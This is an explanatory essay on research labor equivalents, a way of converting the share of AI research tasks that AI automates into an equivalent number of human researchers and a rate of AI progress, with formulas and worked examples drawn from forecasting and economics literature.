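# Research labor equivalents: converting automated AI research tasks into a rate of AI progress

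## Why put a quantity between automated tasks and faster progress?

A research labor equivalent is the amount of human research labor a laboratory would need to produce the same research output without AI as it does with AI, with computing power and every other input held fixed. If 100 researchers working with AI get as much done as 150 would without it, their labor equivalent is 150 researchers, or 1.5 times the actual staff. Forecasters need such a quantity because some of their models of AI progress take as input the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, while others take a multiplier on the speed of progress. Forecasters can convert the share of tasks into a labor equivalent, and then convert the labor equivalent into a speed multiplier.

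Converting automated tasks into a rate of progress is important because AI research, unlike other research, creates products that can do more of it. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that machines smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) recounts that prediction in its report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted in July 2025. The participants agreed that leading AI companies already use their best models to build better ones, but disagreed on whether progress would accelerate or level off.

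### What AI research consists of

Most leading AI companies divide AI research work between two roles. According to Toner and colleagues, research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the same work as a cycle in which researchers come up with ideas and rank them, design and run experiments, and analyze the results, which suggest new ideas.

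*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a much finer breakdown, with over sixty tasks in six categories. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. O*NET is the database that economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its entry closest to an AI researcher begins with the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which fits nearly everything an AI company's technical staff do. In Epoch AI's list, the category "Run" covers monitoring training runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the service that answers users' requests reliable, and each of these is split into single tasks. The list separates two parts of a task where AI seemed likely to automate them at very different times.

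They also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs most of the work. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI describes the ratings as quite subjective. It also warns that a list of human tasks may fit automated research badly, because AI systems that can pass results to one another in other ways may never need to write a summary memo.

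Decisions are the hardest part of the work to place on such a scale because researchers make them throughout all the other parts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude models chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

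### The automated task share

The automated task share, written f (or α in some papers), is the fraction of AI research work that AI can do, weighted by the human time the work used to take. Estimating it requires deciding what counts as automated and how much weight to give each task.

Anthropic's figures show how much the first decision matters. In a staff survey published in December 2025, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Half a year later, the company put Claude's share of its code at 80%. Some of that gap is real progress between the two dates, but code is only one product of research, and a person may still have specified and checked every line. As a compromise, Anthropic's labor market research gives full weight to tasks that AI carries out by itself and half weight to tasks where it assists, then averages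 by the time workers spend on each task. The half weight is a convention, and a weight of one quarter would give a different share from the same data.

The weights matter just as much. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI passed 79% of checks on training runs, completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. The example below uses invented weights for a laboratory with only two tasks, monitoring training runs and writing inference code. It treats the success rate on each task as the share of that task AI can do.

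| Weighting | Monitoring | Inference code | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| Staff hours | 20% | 80% | 36% |
| Economic value | 60% | 40% | 57% |

Monitoring takes few hours here but has high value, since a failed training run wastes a lot of money. Different weights would change the order. None of the three figures is wrong, but a labor equivalent depends on how much staff time AI could free, and only the figure in hours measures that.

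The hours have to come from before automation. People stop spending time on a task once AI does it, so the automated tasks' share of this year's timesheets would shrink toward zero as automation advanced. But hours from before automation can also mislead, because AI changes what a laboratory chooses to do. Anthropic's employees said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise, including exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. For this reason, a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure. That is too harsh if the share is only a first input, but it is a fair objection to treating every hour of AI work as an hour that a researcher would otherwise have had to work.

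### The progress multiplier

The progress multiplier is the rate of AI progress with AI assistance divided by the rate without it. A multiplier of 1.5 means that progress that would take eighteen months without AI assistance takes twelve with it. Nobody can observe the rate without assistance, since no leading laboratory still works without AI.

Comparing a company's current rate of progress with its past rate gives only a rough estimate of the progress multiplier. Suppose that a company's models improve twice as fast this year as they did two years ago. Any part of that speed-up that came from more staff or computing power would make the multiplier smaller than two, while any help that AI already gave two years ago would make it larger. Even access to a company's internal evidence may not settle how much AI contributes. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had such access for its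 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about it.

The size of a speedup also depends on which kind of progress is measured. Software progress means better algorithms and training methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Overall progress also includes growth in computing power itself, from better chips and higher spending. Suppose that better software makes each unit of computing power three times as useful every year, and that the computing power available for training also triples. Those two triplings give a ninefold gain. If AI doubles the speed of software progress and leaves the growth of computing power unchanged,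 software contributes two triplings a year instead of one. The total rises to three triplings, a 27-fold gain. The multiplier is therefore 2 for software progress and 1.5 for overall progress.

The literature has long made this separation. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, modeled software, hardware and spending as distinct sources of progress, and let AI automate research on the first two. He also converted task share directly into speed, guessing that progress in AI research and development would be about 1.3 times faster if AI had automated 20% of the cognitive tasks involved, and about 1.8 times faster at 40%. He called the size of the effect a massive uncertainty.

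### Four ideas from economics

Any such conversion relies on a few ideas that economists use for factories and farms as much as for laboratories.

A production function gives the output for each combination of inputs. For a bakery, it gives the number of loaves that a certain number of bakers, ovens and sacks of flour can make in a day. For AI research, the inputs are labor, from people or AI, and experiment compute, the computing power used to run experiments.

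Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Left and right shoes are complements, so a shop that doubles only its stock of left shoes has no more pairs to sell. Butter and margarine are substitutes in most cakes.

Between those extremes, the elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can make up for another. A family can heat its house with less fuel if it adds insulation, but each new layer saves less than the last, and no amount of insulation can fully replace the boiler. At an elasticity of 0, no substitution is possible, as with the shoes. Below 1, the scarce input limits output however plentiful the other becomes, while above 1, enough of the plentiful input can make up for a shortage of the scarce one.

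Research has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of an input adds less than the one before. Two people looking for lost keys in a living room find them sooner than one, but a tenth person mostly searches places that others have already checked. Davidson expected that doubling research talent would less than double the rate of progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some work can't be split among them.

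The main question for the task share is whether research tasks are complements, and reports from inside the companies suggest that many are. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress likely won't keep pace with those measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. Both companies have an interest in how fast they appear to be moving, and neither report gives a figure for how much the bottlenecks slow progress.

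### Two forecasters

Suppose one forecaster says AI has automated half the tasks in AI research, and another says AI makes AI progress 1.5 times faster. They may want to know whether they disagree.

If Davidson's guesses are right, the two forecasters disagree. A multiplier of 1.5 falls between his two points, at a task share a little under 30%, and a share of one half would make progress more than 1.8 times faster. The first forecaster is then predicting faster progress than the second. But the first forecaster may have been counting tasks, and the automated half may have taken only a tenth of the staff's hours. AI would then free a tenth of everyone's week, which is too little to speed up the remaining work by half, so the first forecaster would be predicting slower progress than the second. Or the half may refer to hours. If the staff move all their freed time to the remaining tasks, software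 progress doubles while computing power grows as before. Overall progress is then 1.5 times faster, as in the example above, so the two forecasters agree exactly.

Toner and colleagues saw this difficulty at the workshop, where experts easily talked past each other because they pictured automation proceeding in different ways. In one picture, AI's share of the work grows and the boost to productivity rises with it, from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then far beyond, as faster progress clears each bottleneck. Another follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up some parts of a process helps less and less because the remaining parts come to take most of the time. In a third, the work keeps expanding to include new tasks that AI cannot yet do. The same rise in AI's share of tasks would therefore suggest that progress is starting to accelerate dramatically under the first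 picture, but that it is nearing a limit under the second.

A labor equivalent lets forecasters who predict different rates of progress compare their numbers at each stage and find where they disagree. The conversion runs from the share of tasks automated to a labor equivalent, then to research output, and then to the rate of progress. For the first step, a forecaster has to estimate how well the automated tasks can substitute for the others and how much work the available AI can supply. The second step brings in experiment compute, which may run short even when labor does not. For the last step, the forecaster has to allow for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, and specify whether the result is software progress or overall progress.

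Published figures tend to measure either the automation of research or its results, rather than the labor equivalent that would connect them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) sorts its measures into inputs, such as agent use and how researchers allocate their time; process, such as research activity; and outputs, such as lines of code, experiments and an index of model capability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) tracks how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. Some input figures look like labor equivalents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which Jungco's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) remarks may sound like several additional researchers. But an agent-workday measures how long agents ran. It does not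 show how many people would have been needed to produce the same research, or whether that would have taken more people, faster people or people who were better at their jobs.

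## What does it mean to say that AI is worth a given number of researchers?

An equation makes the definition of a research labor equivalent exact. Let F be the research that a laboratory produces in a month with N researchers of speed s and skill q, experiment compute C and AI system A. Its labor equivalent is any workforce with number N′, speed s′ and skill q′ for which

F(N′, s′, q′, C, no AI) = F(N, s, q, C, A)

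Both sides get one month because one researcher with enough years could match almost any laboratory's monthly output. They also get the same experiment compute, so that buying more chips does not count as gaining researchers. The definition also needs some limit on the computing power used to run the AI. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a post that proposes labor equivalents as a scale for AI capability, assumes that a company spends as much on running its AI as on salaries.

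### More people, faster people or better people

The equation has many solutions, because increasing the number of staff, their speed or their skill could each make up for the missing AI. Changing only one of these and holding the other two fixed gives a single number.

The parallel equivalent changes only the number of researchers. If it is 3, a laboratory of 100 people would need 300 to make the same progress without AI. The serial equivalent changes only their speed. If it is 3, the same 100 people would have to do everything three times as fast, including reading, writing and meetings. The quality equivalent changes only their skill or judgment.

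Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) describes the serial and parallel versions as choices facing a company. Anthropic had reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model without making clear what the figure meant. If it meant a serial equivalent of 4, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI. In the parallel version, the company instead grows fourfold, and the new people have the same range of skills as the current staff and know the company as well as they do. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calls the two quantities serial and parallel researcher uplift in a post on Anthropic's code output. METR's survey of technical workers asked about serial uplift in months of work and parallel uplift in copies of the respondent.

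A serial equivalent of 4 need not make research four times faster, because experiments do not speed up with the researchers. A week-long training run still takes a week, which would feel like four weeks to someone thinking at four times the normal speed. Redwood Research considers a given increase in headcount much less useful than the same increase in speed, so an AI system's parallel equivalent should be larger than its serial equivalent.

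Quality is the hardest of the three to express as a number, because it is not obvious what "twice as good at choosing experiments" means. One solution is to measure quality against the differences between human researchers. For example, the *AI 2027* scenario defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as a system about twice as far above the best human researchers as those researchers are above the median researcher at a leading company (collected in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

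The quality of a workforce also depends on how its members differ. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. Copies of one AI model tend to have the same biases, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied human team.

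### Effective researchers in economics

Economists needed a common unit for research inputs long before AI could do research, because laboratories pay for equipment and materials as well as people, and those people differ in ability. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combines these inputs by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. The paper calls the result the effective number of researchers, meaning the number of skilled workers the money could have hired. By this measure, the research effort behind the steady doubling of computer chip density grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

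The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by a scientist's salary, so it can differ from the headcount. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the evidence for the OECD, Clancy gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. The industry has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the money goes on things other than labor, it employs only 500 scientists.

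Dividing research spending by a wage also adjusts for talent. If a company hires its best candidates first and pays later recruits less, its spending grows more slowly than its headcount, and each later recruit adds less than one effective researcher. One effective researcher represents an average graduate, because the wage Bloom and colleagues use is the mean income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree.

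A research labor equivalent also expresses mixed inputs as people, but it values AI by what it produces instead of what it costs. The difference is large at an AI company. A laboratory that pays 1,000 researchers $1 million each and spends $9 billion on computing power has 10,000 effective researchers by the method of Bloom and colleagues, even if its staff have never used AI. Its labor equivalent without AI is 1,000. If it then pays $10,000 for an AI system that does the work of one more researcher, its labor equivalent rises by 1, while its number of effective researchers rises by only 0.01.

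### What a figure depends on

Two people can look at the same laboratory and give different equivalents without disagreeing about any fact.

Estimates of how many researchers AI is worth may use different baselines. Redwood Research compares current AI with no AI, or with only the systems of 2020. *A breakdown of AI capability levels* uses the systems publicly available in January 2023, and allows staff time to learn to work with a new model, such as six months. Other estimates compare this year's tools with last year's. If last year's AI made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be with none, and this year's makes them 2.4 times as fast, then they are 1.6 times as fast as they were with last year's tools.

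Measured rates of progress have the same problem. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Researchers already had AI tools in those months, so the estimate does not compare progress with and without AI. That comparison is hard to make even for individual workers. Kwa recounts that METR could not run a randomized trial because developers were so unwilling to give up their AI tools.

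The choice of researcher matters too. Redwood Research imagines recruits similar to a company's current staff. Cunningham's collection includes a definition from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based on an AI system that does the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster and with 30 times more agents. Another definition, by Davidson and Houlden, replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Multiplying 30 by 30 gives 900 in both cases, but 900 top researchers are a very different workforce from 900 typical ones, and neither is equivalent to 30 people working at 30 times normal speed.

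A figure may also describe either the contribution of all the AI a laboratory uses or the contribution of adding a little more. Staff tend to give AI its most useful work first, so additional AI contributes less than the average for the AI already in use. If a laboratory's first thousand agents match 100 researchers and the next thousand match 20 more, the average is 60 researchers per thousand agents, but a manager considering a third thousand should expect them to match fewer than 20.

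Even the AI's total contribution is not a share of the credit, because removing the AI and removing the people could each cause a large loss. An airline would lose all its flights without pilots and all of them without aircraft, so the two losses add up to 200% of its flights. Ajeya Cotra, whose milestones for automation Cunningham also quotes, compares the two losses when she defines "parity" as the point at which removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people. A labor equivalent covers only the loss from removing the AI, so a high value does not mean that the people contribute little.

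### Speed on tasks and value produced

People change what they work on when AI speeds up some tasks. METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time needed for a pull request but not for a document. The engineer still spends half the day on each type of task and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

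There are three ways to calculate the gain. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so the engineer is 1.33 times as fast at the old tasks. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the engineer is 1.5 times as fast at the new tasks. The third measure is the gain in value, which depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a factor of 1.41.

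METR also works through a more extreme case, in which a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| Measure | Pull requests 2 times faster | Pull requests 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Value produced | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Speed on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The increase in value produced falls between the speedup on the old tasks and the speedup on the new ones, as long as people spend their time where it does the most good and know how much AI helps with each task. The speedup on the old tasks is too low because it leaves out the benefit of moving time toward work that AI has made faster. The speedup on the new tasks is too high because nobody without AI would have chosen that mix of work. But people may misjudge how much AI helps them. Kwa cites METR's early-2025 experiment, in which developers thought AI had made them about 20%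 faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have now.

A labor equivalent has to match the value produced. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give a definition that does this. Let e(t, u) be the least time in which someone can produce value u when the tasks take times t. With t₀ for the times without AI and t₁ for the times with it, the gain in value is

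e(t₀, u) / e(t₁, u)

The engineer produces a value of 5.7 in 8 hours with AI and would need about 11.3 hours without it, so the ratio is again 1.41. This is a serial equivalent for one worker, since someone 1.41 times as fast could do those 11.3 hours of work in 8 hours. In general, the ratio can depend on whether u is the value produced before AI or after it. The two ratios are equal if doubling the amount of every task exactly doubles the value.

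The example also answers an objection that a reader raised on Redwood Research's blog. The reader argued that even very fast people without AI would write less code than people with it, because writing code by hand would still be slow compared with their other work. That is true of the engineer, who would write 5.7 documents and 5.7 pull requests at the higher speed, instead of four and eight with AI. But the two outputs have the same value.

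Several common measures are therefore not labor equivalents:

- Hours saved. AI saves the engineer two hours in eight on the old tasks, which looks like a quarter of an extra engineer, but the value produced rises by 41%.
- Lines of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates a serial equivalent of about 2.5 from coding agents. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code would have very little value.
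- Running copies of a model. Like OpenAI's agent-workdays, a count of copies or of the tokens they produce measures only how much AI is at work.

### Work that nobody would have paid for

People do some of the new work only because AI made it quick. Cunningham and his colleagues call such a job a "Cadillac task" when it is worth much less than the time it would have taken by hand. Kwa lists examples from METR, such as diagramming every dependency in a project or redoing a project's entire statistical method to check one result.

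Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began building personal apps once a model could produce a working one at the first attempt. The model cut months of work to minutes, but they judge the gain in value to be modest because he had built almost no apps before. That shows only that an app was worth less to him than the work it took. A job worth 90 hours of his time that takes 100 would also never get done, and finishing it in an hour would be a very large gain. Their case is stronger because earlier AI tools had already reduced the work of building an app, and he still did not think it worth the effort.

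The speedup on the new tasks can overstate their value by an arbitrarily large factor. METR imagines an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and the other 36 hours on ordinary work. Doing the whole week's work without AI would take 156 hours, so the academic looks 3.9 times as productive.

If the academic spends time sensibly, the website is worth at most the 120 hours it would have taken by hand, or the academic would have built it before. It is also worth at least about four hours of ordinary work, or the academic would have done that work instead. The labor equivalent is therefore between 1 and 3.9, and close to 1 if the website was barely worth the four hours. Kwa uses the same argument to set a minimum value for code written with AI. If AI makes a task 25 times faster, each hour the task would have taken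 by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an ordinary hour. He warns that this minimum no longer holds if people write code with AI because it is fun, which they may do.

If a laboratory lost its AI, it would need only enough people to replace what the website contributed to research, and it would not hire anyone to rebuild the website itself. Such contributions are hard to measure in practice because it may take months to learn whether an extra analysis or a quick exploratory experiment was useful.

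### Work that no number of people could do in time

Some work has no parallel equivalent. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, carry out and test improvements over several rounds. Adding people helps only as far as they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, could let more engineers work at once.

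A design problem might have twenty steps, each of which depends on the one before. If a person needs a day for each step and an AI system finishes all twenty in a day, the serial equivalent is 20. A thousand people would still need close to twenty days, so no number of researchers could match the system's speed, and reporting a very large number would be wrong.

AI can also do things that neither more people nor faster people could replace. A commenter on *A breakdown of AI capability levels* pointed out that companies train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, partly by using other AI models to generate training data or grade answers. If this method cannot work without AI, staff working at twice their normal speed might not produce an equally capable model. In that case, the older model that did this work would count as more than doubling the company's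 research labor, even though nobody would have compared it to a second research staff.

The post's author replied that the definition covers only work that employees do or would typically do, and admitted that this makes it less precise. The commenter then noted that it also creates the opposite risk. An AI system might be mediocre at ordinary research work but so good at mass-producing training environments that progress speeds up dramatically, while its labor equivalent stays below 2. A reply to the commenter suggested a threshold that an AI system could meet either by doubling the labor that people would typically do or by making overall AI progress more than 1.5 times faster.

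## How much research labor is an automated task share worth?

Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers and its AI can do half their work, measured by the hours that work used to take. That automated task share could be worth 20 extra researchers or almost 500, depending mainly on how much work the AI supplies and how far plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. In the formulas for converting the automated task share into extra researchers, L is the number of researchers the laboratory employs and f is the automated task share, here 0.5.

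### One worker with a faster tool

Amdahl's law gives the speedup for a worker who has to do all tasks in fixed proportions. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, a job that used to take one hour takes 1 − f hours for the unchanged part and f/s hours for the rest:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The engineer in METR's example spent half the day on pull requests, so f was 0.5, and the formula reproduces the speedups of 1.33 and 1.67 on the old tasks. However fast the AI becomes, the documents still take half the original time, so the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 2. A tenfold gain on the automated half already gives 1.82.

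Amdahl's law gives a serial equivalent because it measures how much faster someone gets through the same mix of work. But when pull requests became five times faster, the engineer changed the mix, and the value produced rose by a factor of 2.24, above Amdahl's limit of 2. A formula for a whole laboratory has to account for such changes unless there is a reason to rule them out.

### Staff who move to the remaining tasks

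Agents can also finish tasks while people do something else. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a note that Kwa wrote in February 2026, models a laboratory in which people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When L researchers concentrate on a fraction 1 − f of the tasks, each of those tasks gets L/(1 − f) of labor instead of L. Kwa assumes that no task can make up for another. He also assumes that AI never holds up the work on its own tasks, because it either runs much faster than people or runs in many copies. The remaining tasks then determine how much research gets done, and the labor equivalent is

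L / (1 − f)

In the example, all 100 people now do the work that used to occupy 50 of them, so each remaining task has twice as many people on it and the laboratory's labor equivalent is 200. This is a parallel equivalent because the extra labor comes from having more people on each task, with nobody working faster. Forecasters can also use the formula to find f. If staff judge that AI is worth as much as having 50% more colleagues, f must be one third.

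Kwa put f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which is equivalent to having 1.33 to 2 times the staff. He describes his inputs as educated guesses, taken from other forecasting models and asking around.

The formula becomes very steep as f approaches 1. Raising the share from 0 to 0.5 adds the equivalent of one more workforce, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds fifty. An error of one percentage point in f therefore hardly matters today but would matter a great deal near full automation. At f = 1 the formula divides by zero, which Kwa's model avoids by letting the share approach 100% without reaching it.

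If people do twice as much on the remaining tasks, and no task can make up for another, the extra effort helps only if the AI also doubles its output on the automated tasks. Those tasks used to take 50 people, so the AI must now do the work of 100. In general, it must do the work of fL/(1 − f) people, which is nine times the staff at f = 0.9. The METR note includes a term for AI labor on each automated task and then ignores it, which is reasonable only while the laboratory has enough computing power to run that many agents.

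### Scarce AI labor and partial substitution

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a formula that works whether AI labor is scarce or plentiful. Its input is the automated labor supply, X, which measures the AI's work on automated tasks as an equivalent number of human researchers. People and AI can both do the automated tasks, but only people can do the others. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ between 0 and 1, and the laboratory assigns people and AI to produce the most research. Proposition 1 gives the labor equivalent, R, in two parts.

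If f is at most X/(L + X):

R = [f^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − f)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If f is at least X/(L + X):

R = L + X

To illustrate the second part, suppose the AI supplies the work of 20 researchers, so that X = 0.2L. If all 100 people moved to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks would get twice its old labor, while each automated task would get only 0.4 times its old labor. The laboratory does better by keeping 40 people on the automated tasks, where they and the AI together do the work of 60, and putting the other 60 people on the rest. Every task then gets 1.2 times its old labor, so the laboratory does the work of 120 researchers.

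The value of σ makes no difference here because no task is scarcer than any other. The exact share f doesn't matter either, as long as it is above the threshold X/(L + X). With X = 0.2L, the threshold is one sixth, and every f above it gives the same 1.2. A laboratory that improved its AI from being able to do 50% of the work to 90% would gain nothing, because the same AI labor would be spread over more tasks.

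When the AI does the work of 100 researchers, the threshold is exactly 0.5 and R is 200, or L/(1 − f), again at any σ. Whether tasks can substitute for one another matters only when the AI does more work than this. If they cannot, R stays at 200 however much AI the laboratory adds.

Now let σ be 0.5 and X be 10L. All the people work on the remaining tasks, which get 2 times their old labor, and the automated tasks get 20 times theirs. At this σ the formula is a harmonic mean, which takes the average of the reciprocals and turns it back over:

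1 / (0.5/2 + 0.5/20) = 3.6

The equivalent is above 2 because the abundant work partly makes up for the scarce work. For example, a laboratory with far more engineering effort can analyze each experiment in many more ways, so its scientists need less judgment to see which result matters. But the scarce work is still the main limit on output, and eleven times the labor (the staff plus ten times as much AI) yields only 3.6 times the research.

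Unlimited AI labor would not remove the shortage either. Tadepalli shows that the equivalent can never exceed

L · (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

This ceiling is 4 times the staff at σ = 0.5, and AI labor equal to ten times the staff already reaches 91% of it. At σ = 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's main calculation, the ceiling is about 5.9 times the staff.

| AI labor supplied | Elasticity (σ) | Labor equivalent at f = 0.5 |
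|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times the staff | any | 1.2 times the staff |
| equal to the staff | any | 2.0 |
| 10 times the staff | 0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times the staff | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 times the staff | 0.61 | 4.3 |
| unlimited | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| unlimited | 0.61 | 5.9 |

### The same step in earlier models

Forecasters were converting task shares into labor before AI did much research. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his 2023 study, measures the combined output of people and AI in "remote human worker equivalents", its term for labor equivalents. He specifies remote workers because AI without a robot body can't do physical work.

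According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, his model makes the conversion in three constant-elasticity production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function combines capital, labor, computing power and the current level of automation. In 2023, the model's median forecast was that AI able to do all cognitive work would arrive in 2045.

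Davidson also saw that a task share alone is not enough, and he distinguishes AI that can "perform" half of all tasks from AI that could "fully automate" them. If there is only enough computing power to run one copy, even a very capable system replaces hardly anyone. To fully automate a task, AI has to do more of it than all the people who did it before, and that amount grows if earlier automation has moved extra people onto the task. Tadepalli's threshold is the same requirement written as a formula.

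Davidson weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020, so the weights in his share differ from those in f. If a laboratory's best-paid staff do the work that is hardest to automate, its share would be lower by pay than by hours. The formula L/(1 − f) gives 1.25 at a share of 20% and 1.67 at 40%. These figures are close to Davidson's early guesses of 1.3 and 1.8, although he was estimating speed rather than labor.

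*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the world economy, counts "digital workers" on each automated task. Their number is the computing power assigned to the task divided by the computing power needed to do one person's work on it. The model adds people and digital workers on the same task together, then combines the tasks with a constant elasticity, as in Tadepalli's model. *GATE* applies this to all the labor in the economy and leaves out the automation of research, so a laboratory can use the structure of the calculation but not the results.

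### Plentiful agents with limited reach

All these models assume that the same tasks recur every month. Monitoring training runs does recur, but an improvement to an algorithm can be found only once. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares finding these improvements to picking apples from a tree. Agents are cheap and plentiful but can reach only the low apples, while people are slower but can reach all of them.

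Suppose a tree has 100 apples, half of them low, and a laboratory's staff pick half of the remaining apples each month. After one month, 25 low and 25 high apples remain. Agents join in and quickly clear the low ones, while the staff pick half of the high ones, which leaves 12.5 apples on average. People alone would have needed two months to get from 50 to 12.5, so the laboratory's labor equivalent for that month is twice its staff. The next month, the agents have no low apples left to pick. The staff pick half of what remains, as they would have without AI, so the labor equivalent falls back to the size of the staff.

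The formula L/(1 − f) would have given 2 for both months. In the apple-picking model, agents bring progress forward once but do not permanently speed it up, and doubling their number does not double the benefit. In spring 2026, Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents on optimization problems at about one week of a professional's work in one passage and about a month in another, based on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence.

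Some of that evidence comes from a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes across 77 successive records. The two researchers describe improvements of 1.2% and 0.9% credited to AI, while Muon, a new training method that people developed, cut the time by 21%. In another test, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a training program over two days. The agent found about 20 improvements that he had missed when working by hand, for a combined gain of 11%.

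These results show that agents' gains were shallow at the time, but not how quickly later models would make deeper ones. A stronger model brings more improvements within reach, and if new models arrive often enough, the separate gains would look like a steady speedup. People's discoveries may also create new easy improvements for agents to find, a possibility the theoretical model excludes. A labor equivalent therefore needs to specify the period it covers, because an agent that does a week's worth of work in its first week may do much less in its second.

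### Machines that do more tasks and do them better

So far, better AI has meant either a larger f or a larger X. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) includes both kinds of improvement in one model, which covers research in any field and every research machine, from microscopes to AI. In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines. Its progress depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks, which Jones writes as θ. His θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

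Jones works through cases where a third of the budget is spent on machines and θ is −1. In his model, progress is proportional to research output, so the last column gives the change in both.

| Change in the machines | Research output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Infinitely productive at their current tasks | 2.25 |
| The same, but for only half of those tasks | 1.44 |
| Take over all human tasks at their current productivity, having done half of all tasks before | 2.25 |
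| Infinitely productive, and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| Infinitely productive, and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

Neither automating more tasks nor making machines better at the tasks they do achieves much without the other. Jones calculates that even if machines are infinitely good at their tasks, a tenfold acceleration requires them to take over about half of the remaining human tasks.

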